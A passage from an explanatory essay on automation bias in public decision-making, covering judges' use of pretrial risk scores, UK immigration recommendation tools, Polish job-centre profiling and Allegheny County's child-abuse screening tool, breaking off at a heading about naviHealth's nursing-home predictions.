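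Judges may have aims other than those the law sets. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues reported in *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021) that judges in three other jurisdictions used a defendant's record and past violence to assess blameworthiness as well as risk. A judge who detains people because they seem blameworthy will look inaccurate by a measure that counts only misconduct. Angelova and colleagues checked for such aims by repeating the analysis within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Favouritism towards one of those groups is therefore unlikely to explain the judges' worse performance, but the analysis cannot rule out sympathy for, say, a defendant who cares for a sick parent.

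They also measured racial fairness by comparing release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of judges produced a smaller racial gap than the algorithm would have, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer. So there is little evidence that the less accurate judges were sacrificing accuracy for fairness. The comparison holds each judge's release rate fixed, so it can't be used to determine how many people a city should detain.

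### The Dane County trial

In the Dane County trial, the judge received a printout in a random half of cases, which raised agreement with the printout's recommendation by 5.6 percentage points. Splitting Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts by type of recommendation shows where the rise came from.

| Recommendation | Followed without printout | Followed with printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
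| Signature bond | 85% (510 of 599) | 89% (543 of 613) |

The shift was larger for cash bail, though the difference is small enough that chance could explain it. One would expect a larger shift there if judges risk more by ignoring a warning than by ignoring reassurance. Imai and colleagues also found tentative signs that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

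*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results for cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with a two-year follow-up. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. The lawyers on both sides also received the printout, so their arguments may have contributed to this effect.

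The printout did not change outcomes. Defendants were arrested for a new crime in 28% of cases with it and 27% without it, and missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly. Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and the type of bail seems to have affected the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If the other 95% would have behaved the same on a signature bond or cash bail, even much better decisions would have done little to reduce misconduct.

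Ben-Michael and colleagues instead measured how often the judge made the wrong decision. They counted it as an error to require cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or to grant a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved. The printout did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Following the formula in every case would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, mainly because it would have required cash from more people who would have behaved well without it.

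This result does not necessarily contradict that of Angelova and colleagues, because the two studies make different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release as many people as the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the formula's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail in 36% of cases, whereas the judge working without the printout required it in 25%. Some of the formula's errors therefore come from where officials set the threshold, and the formula might still rank defendants as well as the judge does. Whether the judge or the formula does better also depends on how much each kind of error matters. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judge only if needlessly requiring cash bail is at least 1.6 times as bad as wrongly granting a signature bond.

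Weak effects like those in Dane County are common. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courts, concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Albright's larger estimate for Kentucky applies only to marginal cases. *Man and Machine* also cites a review of six pretrial tools that found accuracy scores between 0.64 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges have reason to override tools of that quality sometimes, but they may not choose the right cases.

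### Does following the score protect a judge?

Surden (2019), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes how following a risk score can protect a judge from blame. If a judge releases someone with a high score and that person commits a crime, critics can point to a precise-looking prediction in the record that the judge chose to override. A judge who follows the recommendation can cite the score as a justification. Surden considers this a problem because the score appears more exact than it is, because responsibility shifts from the judge to the system, and because that responsibility also leaves the public sector when a company owns the system.

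The argument rests on a prediction about blame, which researchers tested in two survey experiments on Americans. Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decided alone. In the others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both advised the judge, who either accepted advice to grant probation or rejected advice to imprison the driver. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

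In the first experiment, with about 2,800 respondents, the judge who followed the algorithm's advice received slightly more blame than the judge who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale, so accepting the advice did not protect the judge from blame. The judge who rejected the advice received about 6% more than the judge who decided alone, and the difference between following and rejecting it was not statistically significant. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less for it. In the second experiment, with 1,423 respondents, the effects were smaller and no longer statistically significant.

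The second experiment also explored why following the algorithm did not protect judges from blame. Many respondents thought that a judge who followed it should have relied more on their own judgement, and these respondents assigned more blame than others did. When the judge rejected the advice, the respondents who trusted experts most blamed the judge about a third more than those who trusted experts least. Only the most trusting respondents, a minority, blamed that judge more than one who had decided alone. Surden's prediction may therefore hold for some audiences, even though it failed for the public as a whole.

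The experiments are good evidence against a general public tendency to excuse judges who follow algorithms, but weaker evidence about what judges face in practice. Respondents read a short, neutral account of a sentencing decision, whereas an elected judge has to worry about a hostile newspaper or an opponent's advertisement that headlines the ignored score. Colleagues and superiors may judge a departure from the recommendation differently from the public, as may jurors in a malpractice case against a doctor. Mistaken beliefs about blame can also influence decisions, since in Albright's cost model a judge who wrongly expects less blame for following a recommendation behaves exactly like one who is right.

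### How judges say they use the scores

Many judges expect to be blamed for releasing someone dangerous. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges assigned to pretrial hearings in four large US criminal courts, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. Judges in one county had a rule named after the local newspaper, which one of them defined as "not wanting to end up in the newspaper tomorrow". They described no similar danger in detaining someone harmless.

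Some judges used the score to protect themselves. One, whom Esthappan calls Hall, admitted citing it to justify setting a bond when a victim wanted the defendant locked up. Hall used the score to defend leniency, although Esthappan's main argument is that judges cited scores to legitimise harsh decisions. When a score was politically unhelpful, judges would say they were ruling "despite" it, add a few words about the case and move on.

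Judges relied on the scores differently when they were short of time. A judge called Brown normally looked for the reasons behind a high score before deciding whether to agree with it. With no time to prepare, Brown opened the file and went straight to the score. Other judges also doubted the scores' accuracy but relied on them when they had little other information.

Judges were most willing to depart from a score when it conflicted with their view of the charge. A judge called Garcia dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. Esthappan later watched Garcia detain a man with a low score for carrying a high-capacity ammunition magazine. The tool did not take weapons into account, so Garcia may have been using relevant information it lacked, as the better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did.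 Or Garcia may have been reacting to a frightening detail that was little help in predicting what the man would do next. An interview cannot establish which explanation is right, because it provides no record of how similar defendants behaved after release.

Interviews can establish that judges have these motives and are aware of them, and Hall's admission is persuasive partly because it is unflattering. But we can't tell from interviews how often a score changes a decision. Hall might have set the same bond without a score and only explained it differently. The judges were also volunteers describing their own work, and those who follow scores without thinking may be the least likely to say so.

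In a 2019 national survey that Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the risk scores, while 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. At least 16% of the judges therefore regularly made decisions that matched the recommendations without agreeing with the scores as often. Some of them may have deferred to a tool they doubted, and others may have had their own reasons for reaching the same decision.

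## Caseworkers who must explain a rejection: British immigration enforcement and Polish job centres

A Kentucky judge who had to explain an override could just say "flight risk" on the telephone. Caseworkers in government offices usually have less freedom than judges. They work through a queue, a manager can see what they do, and their software fixes how many steps each choice takes. Immigration enforcement staff in the UK and job-centre clerks in Poland used systems that required them to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

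### How IPIC presents a case

The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to suggest what enforcement staff should work on next. The tool follows rules the ministry wrote and does not learn from past cases as a machine-learning system would. Each rule includes people who meet certain conditions, excludes others, and recommends an immigration action for staff to consider. The Home Office gave this description to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, whose *Decision notice* (2024) quotes it at length. The conditions are secret, but a rule could, for example, select people whose last appeal has failed and exclude anyone who has since made a new application.

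The tool applies its rules to the widest possible pool of records, managers narrow the results to suit current priorities, and the officer sees the remaining cases listed in order of priority. For each case, the officer accepts the recommendation if they judge the action appropriate and otherwise rejects it.

An officer can accept a recommendation without explanation, but has to choose a reason from a drop-down menu to reject one. The officer can change either decision afterwards, but has longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. After an acceptance, someone still has to enter the action in the Home Office's main casework systems. Managers can run reports on activity in the tool.

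The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the training material after a year of freedom-of-information requests. The group's *Automating the hostile environment*, published in October 2024, argues that the design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations. It asks what would stop staff facing "punishing targets and casework backlogs" from approving them simply because that is less work.

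Choosing a reason from the menu takes a few seconds, but finding one probably takes longer. An officer could accept a recommendation after a glance at the record, whereas to reject it for a stated reason they have to find something wrong with it. The time limits add to the imbalance, because officers have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance, possibly because staff may already have acted on an accepted recommendation.

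Officers also need to catch errors in the records, because a sound rule applied to a wrong record produces a wrong recommendation. Privacy International says thousands of people have already been listed with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. An officer who checks the recommendation against the same faulty record will find that the two match.

### What the order of the list decides

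The Home Office and its critics disagree about what IPIC recommends. The ministry told the ICO that the tool only suggests which case a caseworker should take up next. It said the tool does not recommend whether to grant an application or release someone on bail, and that staff do not use it to decide on removal directions or bail conditions. But according to Privacy International, the training material mentions recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens already in the UK could apply to stay after Brexit.

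Both accounts could be accurate if IPIC recommends reviewing a person's bail conditions without proposing new ones. The ICO read the unredacted material and did not agree that it showed a broader use than the Home Office had admitted. But the Home Office defines "accept" as meaning that the immigration action is appropriate, which is a judgement about the action as well as about whose case should be dealt with next.

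The Home Office argued that it had to keep the rules secret because people could use them to make their cases "extremely low priority" and so evade enforcement. If that is right, a case's priority affects whether enforcement happens at all. Staff can reject a recommendation they see, but they have nothing to reject when the rules wrongly omit a case or rank it too low for anyone to reach. This resembles the omission errors in Skitka's flight simulator, where students missed events because the aid had not prompted them.

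### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office says there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that it encourages staff to reject one when the action is inappropriate. It defends the menu of reasons as a way to find faulty rules. It also says that accepting a recommendation triggers nothing by itself, and that a person reviews every recommendation where the ministry makes a decision affecting a migrant.

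The separate entry in the casework system is a safeguard because it gives the officer a second chance to notice a mistake. It helps less if the officer just copies the accepted action across without looking at the case again. The point about targets addresses only part of the criticism. An office with no target for acceptances can still expect staff to clear a certain number of cases a day, which makes the quicker choice attractive, whether that is accepting or rejecting. Activity reports could also put pressure on officers who think a manager will ask about an unusual number of rejections, though nothing published shows managers using the reports that way.

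The ICO accepted the central parts of this account in its decision of 11 November 2024. It agreed that IPIC only makes recommendations, that the Home Office encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that accepting a recommendation does not by itself trigger an action. It found support for these points in the user guides. The decision includes the Home Office's statement about targets as background, but the ICO did not examine it separately.

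That decision settled a dispute that began in October 2023, when a member of the public asked for IPIC's training materials and the information it shows to caseworkers. The Home Office at first refused to release either. It released redacted guides a year later, after the ICO issued a formal notice to obtain its response. The requester argued that knowing what a tool recommends is not enough to manipulate it, because a migrant would also need to know how the rules weigh each fact and be able to change those facts. The ICO nevertheless found that releasing the remaining details would be likely to help people evade immigration controls.

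To reach that conclusion, the regulator had to understand how IPIC works but not how officers behave when they use it. A user guide can show that staff are allowed, and even encouraged, to reject recommendations, but not how often they do so or whether they reject the right ones.

No acceptance rate for IPIC has been found. Even if the Home Office published one, it would not show whether officers accept recommendations out of deference or because the rules behind them are good. A better test would remove the menu for a random half of recommendations and compare rejection rates. If officers rejected 5% with the menu and 9% without it, the requirement would be preventing nearly half of the rejections they would otherwise make. A senior officer could then review a sample from each half to see whether the extra rejections were justified.

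The Home Office says it reviews all data and business rules once a year, using a random sample of data from a rule or feature. This review could reveal a rule that selects the wrong people, but it would not show whether officers notice when a rule has failed.

### The GPS-tag review tool

A second Home Office tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, covers people who must wear a GPS ankle tag as a condition of immigration bail. Staff review each person's tag every three months. The tool uses an automated "harm score" to set the minimum time the person will wear the tag. It then recommends either keeping the tag or moving the person to a device that is not attached to the body but requires them to submit biometric information several times a day. This description comes from Privacy International's evidence, as summarised in Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used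 in immigration enforcement*.

A recommendation to keep someone tagged seems more like a decision about that person than a place in a queue does. If a caseworker wrongly accepts it, the person may keep the tag for another three months before the next review. The minimum period also makes the harm score look more like a rule than ordinary advice, because the score fixes the earliest date the tag can come off unless a caseworker departs from it. Later reviews would start from that date.

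Home Office figures reported by Computer Weekly show that staff used the tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day. The figures don't measure how often caseworkers disagreed with the tool. It is disputed whether the Home Office stopped using it in August 2023. Two years later, Privacy International was still asking the regulator to stop its use.

The group made that request in a 94-page complaint about both tools, filed with the regulator on 18 August 2025. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* says human involvement often appears limited, and blames unclear guidance and "design nudges" towards acceptance. It argues that some decisions may in effect be fully automated, which would bring them under stricter rules in UK data protection law. It also says the Home Office may never have carried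 out the required privacy assessment for the tag tool.

The group had succeeded with a related complaint before. In March 2024 the regulator issued the Home Office an enforcement notice and a warning over a pilot that put GPS tags on up to 600 migrants. The ICO (2024) found that the Home Office had not properly assessed how far the tracking intruded on the migrants' privacy. The regulator had been discussing the pilot with the Home Office since August 2022, so the case took about 19 months. However, that case concerned the collection of location data, not whether staff were deferring to a recommendation.

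The newer complaint has no known outcome. Computer Weekly reported that the regulator was investigating, and in May 2026 Privacy International's page on the complaint still listed no result. The Home Office does not appear to have withdrawn IPIC. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), an October report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, lists IPIC among the tools the immigration system is testing or using. The regulator found in 2024 that staff may reject a recommendation, but this does not settle the complaint in the Home Office's favour, because their review may still not be thorough enough.

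### Three profiles for Poland's unemployed

A reported override rate does exist for the system that Polish job centres introduced in 2014. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person using a computer program, which combined the answers with registration details such as age, education and time out of work. The program converted 24 items of information into points. It used the points to estimate how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to enter it, and assigned one of three profiles.

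The first profile was for people who needed little more than job offers, the second for people who might benefit from training or other support, and the third for people the program rated as furthest from work. The profile determined which kinds of help a job centre could offer, and people with the third profile could get few of them. Clerks could change a profile if they disagreed with it. They had to justify their decision only if they changed it.

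Clerks reportedly changed about 0.58% of profiles. By comparison, bail judges overrode 18% of recommendations in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, and US immigration officers departed from 3% of detention recommendations.

The low rate suggests that clerks deferred to the program, though it does not prove this by itself. If clerks had changed every profile they thought was wrong, they would have agreed with a 24-item questionnaire in more than 99% of cases, which is hard to believe. If clerks working without the program would have chosen a different profile for only 5% of people, then they acted on about one in nine of their disagreements. The true share of people for whom they would have chosen differently is unknown, because there was no comparison group of clerks who assigned profiles unaided.

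The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, criticised the system in its 2015 report *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*. Clerks reportedly said they left profiles unchanged because they lacked time, feared how their supervisors would react, or believed the program was more objective than they were. Only the last reason involves believing the profile. Their answers don't show how much each reason mattered, so the 0.58% can't be attributed entirely to the justification requirement.

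The figure may also miss some disagreement. Clerks asked the questions and entered the answers, so a clerk who expected an unhelpful profile could have reworded a question or interpreted a vague answer generously to get the profile they wanted. The records would then have shown agreement. People have more reason to use such workarounds when a formal override is difficult.

Poland abolished the profiling in 2019 because of a legal challenge by the country's human rights commissioner, not because clerks deferred to it. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government had acted unconstitutionally by setting out the data to be used in a ministerial regulation instead of a statute. Parliament could have met that objection by writing the list of data into law, without changing the three profiles or the override procedure.

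### Reasons for rejecting, accepting or both

Institutions have good reason to ask people to explain an override. Someone who has to give a reason may notice that they don't have one, and a reviewer can later check the reason against the file. At ICE, inspectors found that most of the overrides they examined lacked sufficient justification. Overrides can also be worse than the advice they replace, as they were for most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, and an institution will find it hard to tell good overrides from bad ones if staff don't explain them.

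Officers' reasons for rejecting a recommendation are especially useful with a rule-based tool such as IPIC. If 80 officers reject recommendations from the same rule because the person has a new application pending, someone can add that condition to the rule. Correcting a machine-learning model is usually less direct, because its errors may not come from a single editable condition.

But this feedback depends on officers being willing to reject recommendations. Having to explain each rejection can make them less willing, which helps to hide faulty rules. Suppose a faulty rule produces 100 bad recommendations. If officers reject 80, the pattern is obvious. If the extra work leads them to reject only five, the rule looks nearly perfect, and the 95 acceptances come with no explanation that might reveal the problem.

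A small burden matters less the more the officer cares about the result. Suppose an officer would give up ten minutes to avoid a wrong decision of either kind, and that rejecting a recommendation takes one minute longer than accepting it. If *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, accepting has an expected loss of 10*p* minutes and rejecting has an expected loss of 10(1 − *p*) + 1 minutes. The officer should therefore reject when *p* is above 55%. If both choices took equally long, the threshold would be 50%.

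An officer who would give up only two minutes to avoid a mistake will reject the recommendation only if *p* is above 75%. One who would give up just one minute will never reject it, even when certain that it is wrong. The extra step therefore most influences people who are tired, overloaded or unlikely to hear about the consequences of a mistake. In immigration enforcement, those consequences fall mainly on the migrant, and the officer may never learn of them.

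In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers missed more errors when rejecting took more effort, but they also raised fewer false alarms, which roughly offset the missed errors. This is a reason not to exaggerate the harm of a one-sided requirement, which might do no damage on a task where people reject too much. It would do more damage if the advice were often wrong in ways that staff could recognise, or if wrongly accepting the advice did much more harm than wrongly rejecting it.

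Requiring a reason for both choices would make accepting a recommendation as much work as rejecting it. In the example, each choice would take an extra minute, and the officer would again reject whenever the recommendation was more likely wrong than right. A reviewer could also compare the reasons for good and bad acceptances, which is impossible when officers explain only rejections.

The drawback of requiring a reason for every decision is the extra work. If officers reject 5% of 1,000 recommendations and each explanation takes a minute, explaining only the rejections takes 50 minutes, while explaining every decision takes almost 17 hours. Staff under that much pressure would soon pick the first reason on the menu or paste the same sentence into every file. Such reasons would be useless to a reviewer, and giving them might leave staff less time to read the case.

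Asking for a reason in a random tenth of cases, whatever the officer chooses, would avoid most of this work. It would take about 100 minutes per 1,000 recommendations and add the same expected work whether the officer accepts or rejects a recommendation. The sample would include some acceptances, so a supervisor could check whether officers had read the files. However, it would miss most bad overrides, so an institution that wants to check every override might still need a reason for each one.

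An institution that requires reasons for only one choice should consider which choice can do more harm. Kentucky asked judges to explain a departure from a recommendation to release, so the harsher decision required an explanation. Under IPIC, officers must explain a decision not to proceed with an enforcement action. This makes sense if officers too often drop cases without good reason. If the greater danger is action against the wrong person, there is a stronger case for requiring an explanation from officers who accept the recommendation.

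## Child-abuse hotline screening in Allegheny County

Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, must give a reason only when they decline to investigate a family in the highest-risk group, whereas British immigration officers must give one whenever they reject a recommendation from IPIC. In its first 17 months, the county's screening tool gave staff thousands of wrong scores, mainly because of a software fault. This let researchers study how professionals handled bad advice about real children, which would be unethical to arrange as an experiment.

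### How the tool scores a report

A screener takes the call, looks up the family in county records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires the county to investigate some reports, including those of physical and sexual abuse. Staff have discretion over the rest, such as reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. Discretionary reports make up about four-fifths of the total, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

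Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to advise staff on discretionary reports since August 2016. The first version, used until late 2018, contained two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Both used records of the family's contact with child welfare, the courts, behavioural health services and public benefits. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and showed staff only the highest score from either model for any child in the report. If one child scored 12 and 17 on the two models and a sibling scored 9 and 5, the screen showed 17.

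When any child's foster-care score reached 18, the screen labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that staff should investigate. A supervisor could still override the label after documenting the reasons (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). Supervisors decide every case anyway, so the rule mainly requires them to justify overrides, though researchers usually describe it as requiring a supervisor's approval.

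### A fault that hid family histories

The tool's live database queries sometimes returned a zero where a family had a record, so a parent with several earlier child-welfare cases could count as having none. Other scores were wrong because the facts changed after the call, for example when staff identified a different person as the alleged abuser. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

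Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova repeated the analysis with regression models in a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The new analysis covers 12,680 discretionary reports from before the tool's introduction and 10,946 from the 17 months after it. In the later group, the displayed score was correct for only 22% of reports, too low for 53% and too high for 24%. Most errors were small, but a small error could move a report across the threshold of 18. More than two-thirds of the reports that should have had the mandatory label lacked it.

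| Correct foster-care score | Label shown | Label not shown |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or more | 891 | 1,958 |
| Below 18 | 41 | 8,056 |

The scoring errors work as a natural experiment because staff did not choose which scores would be wrong, and researchers could calculate the correct ones afterwards. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated reports with the same score equally often, whether or not it was correct.

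These errors were not random, unlike those that researchers plant in an experiment. A false zero changes a family's score only if the family has a record, so families whose scores were too low probably had longer histories than others with the same displayed score. Fogliato and colleagues found that the errors were partly predictable from other facts about the report.

### How staff responded to the scores

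Staff decisions matched the tool's scores more often after its introduction. Among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards, with a sharp rise in the month of its introduction. The later analysis, which selects cases somewhat differently, found a rise from 65% to 77% for these reports and a fall from 61% to 49% for all others. The county has a limited number of caseworkers, so investigating more high-scoring families left less capacity for the rest.

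The override rule probably explains little of this rise, because staff investigated high-risk reports about equally often with and without the label. Many of the unlabelled reports still had fairly high scores. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to family history in general. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' analysis, staff declined to investigate about a third of the labelled reports. By comparison, Polish job-centre clerks changed fewer than 1% of profiles.

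Staff were good at finding high-risk families whose scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. These investigations also seem to have been worthwhile, because the county opened a case for services after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigations. The caseworkers who visit families do not see the score, so it could not have directly influenced their findings.

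These results rule out the possibility that staff simply followed the scores, but low scores may still have influenced them. Suppose staff would have investigated 85 of 100 high-risk families after seeing the correct scores, but investigated only 75 because the scores shown were too low. The errors would have prevented ten investigations, yet the 75% rate would still be well above the rate for families who really were at lower risk. Researchers could measure this effect only by comparing these families with similar ones whose scores were correct, which is difficult when the errors are not random.

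There is less evidence that staff caught scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they investigated overscored reports about as often as reports that correctly had the same score, as they would if they were following the displayed score. They may still have had good reasons to investigate, since Fogliato and colleagues found that these investigations were no less likely to lead to services than comparable investigations of correctly scored reports.

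The two papers give different impressions of how staff responded when the tool wrongly showed the mandatory label. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that staff investigated 57% of these cases, against 66% of all cases with the label, and conclude that staff were more likely to override the label when it was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues instead compare wrongly labelled reports with similar unlabelled ones. Their estimates imply that the label multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4, and these investigations were less likely to lead to services, which suggests automation bias. Both findings could be true if staff overrode some wrong labels and followed others. But the later analysis had only 41 wrongly labelled reports, and its result was not statistically significant at the researchers' strict threshold (*p* = 0.02, against 0.01).

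### What staff knew that the score left out

The fault put zeros into the tool's calculation but left the county's records intact, so staff who opened the file could still see the family's history. They had also heard the allegation, which the first version of the tool did not use. Many had screened calls before 2016, so they knew how to assess a file without a score.

Staff could make a good decision without discovering the fault. A screener who had read a long history and heard a serious allegation could recommend an investigation without asking why the score was only 12. The tool didn't show reasons for its scores, which De-Arteaga and colleagues think could have helped or hurt decisions. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the file.

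In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues give examples of staff using such knowledge. They observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the office in 2021. One screener described a case in which the score seemed high because the tool had counted the history of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another case, the score was low, but the caller had raised concerns about a visiting relative. Staff also gave less weight to repeated reports from parents in custody disputes, although each report can raise the score. The county added broad types of allegation to the tool in 2018, but a category such as "neglect" leaves out most of what a caller says.

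Staff sometimes misunderstood the tool whose scores they were correcting. Many believed that adding people to a report raised the score, but additional children lowered it. The county had told staff little about how the tool worked because the tool's designers feared that they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff experimented instead, for example by leaving out a relative to see how the score changed. A screener who misunderstands the tool may override an accurate score because they think it is wrong.

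### Pressure not to override too often

An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label. Staff knew of no official limit on overrides, but several felt they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. One supervisor talked through high scores with screeners "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some staff told Kawakami and colleagues that, under this pressure, they had followed the score against their own judgement.

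One call screener told researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener change a recommendation from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it," even though the score was too low to trigger the mandatory label.

The tool's designers wanted the written explanation for an override to make staff slow down and reflect. Staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Some said that when they questioned a score, they only got an explanation of why it was right. They had largely stopped giving feedback, and believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before.

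Supervisors also felt pressure not to open investigations, because caseworkers complained when they had to investigate families who did not seem to need it. Caseworkers could not see the score, so supervisors could not easily cite it to justify their decisions.

Some staff find the score irrelevant. The designers reply that screeners tend to focus on whether a child is safe now and neglect longer-term risk, so they designed the tool to predict two years ahead. In 2018 a deputy director of the department described getting screeners to trust the score as "a process". But some staff objected to the goal as well as the technology. They saw immediate safety as their job, and one pointed out that the county itself removes children from their homes. The tool may therefore be partly predicting the county's own future decisions.

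These accounts come from 13 people. The researchers watched them make only 21 recommendations or decisions with the tool, which is too few to show how often the pressure changed a decision. The interviews took place more than three years after the period of wrong scores, so staff may have become less independent since then.

### Staff discretion and racial gaps

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. They used corrected scores for reports from August 2016 to May 2018.

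| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

When staff used the tool, the gap was less than half what the tool would have produced alone, but only about two points smaller than before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues found a nine-point gap both before and after the tool was introduced, compared with 15 points for the tool alone. County leaders say the tool never decides by itself, so the larger gaps show a risk of full automation, not the results of the county's practice.

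Staff disagreed with both high and low scores, for Black and white children alike. They declined to investigate 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children despite scores of 15 or more. They investigated 13.1% of all Black children and, by Cheng and colleagues' totals, about 19.5% of all white children despite scores below 15. Staff often thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past use of public services, which tends to be higher among Black families. Five screeners also said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. One supervisor said the smaller gap was unintended.

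Cheng and colleagues also found that the tool alone predicted its intended outcomes better than staff did, so a smaller gap does not by itself mean better decisions. Staff may have been right to put immediate safety first, but some of their disagreements with the tool could have left children at risk.

### The county's evaluation

The county's main defence of the tool is an evaluation it commissioned from researchers at Stanford University. They compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021, when the second version was in use. The county reports that low-risk children became less likely to face an investigation and high-risk children substantially more likely. The racial gap in investigations shrank by 32%, but the change was not statistically significant. The county also cites a separate analysis of its data that found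 a significant reduction of 46%.

The Stanford comparison cannot isolate the tool's effect, because other policies changed at the same time and the pandemic covered most of the later period. It also cannot test the complaint that staff felt pressure to agree with the tool, because it measured which families the county investigated and what happened to them.

The county was still using the tool in October 2026. On its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county describes the tool as a way to "support, not replace" professional judgement. More recent research on how staff use such scores comes from other counties.

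### What would have to be true elsewhere

A similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado, had little influence on caseworkers' decisions. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings where caseworkers discussed 207 reports, some of them with access to the score. They found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, and no significant association between scores and decisions. Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range. When a score contradicted their view, they usually discounted it, saying the tool relied too much on the past or lacked context.

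Allegheny staff used the same kind of reasoning to catch real errors, so people can also use contextual knowledge to justify ignoring a correct score. Allegheny's result was favourable because staff gave the score some weight but still overrode it. Douglas County told its caseworkers that scores did not require any particular action, which may be one reason the caseworkers gave the scores so little weight. The recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, when caseworkers had little experience with it.

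The order in which staff see the information probably matters too. Allegheny's screeners gather the facts and form a recommendation before they run the tool, so the score is less likely to anchor them. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, describes teams that consulted the score only after someone had read the whole allegation aloud. Staff would probably judge less independently in an office that puts the score at the top of the file.

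Staff also need information that does not share the tool's errors. In Allegheny, the tool miscalculated scores from correct records, whereas critics of IPIC say that some Home Office records are wrong. Staff also need enough time to read the file, and managers who accept that some overrides are part of the job.

Finally, staff need the skill to judge a case without the tool. Professional training does not guarantee this, since physicians have also failed to notice when AI advice was wrong. Allegheny's staff had an advantage when the tool produced wrong scores because many had done the job before it was introduced. By 2021, only four of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed said they had worked without the tool, and the number will keep falling as experienced staff leave.

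## Predicted nursing-home stays and the staff told to meet them

Some of Allegheny County's staff sensed a limit on how often they could override the score, but nobody had told them a number. In 2023, managers at naviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home coverage for American health insurers, told staff in writing to keep patients' total days in nursing homes within 1% of what an algorithm had predicted.

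The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for Americans aged 65 and over. The government pays these plans a fixed amount per member, so a plan saves money when a member leaves a nursing home sooner. But the plan must cover whatever traditional Medicare would, which can include up to 100 days of skilled nursing care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

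### How nH Predict estimates a stay

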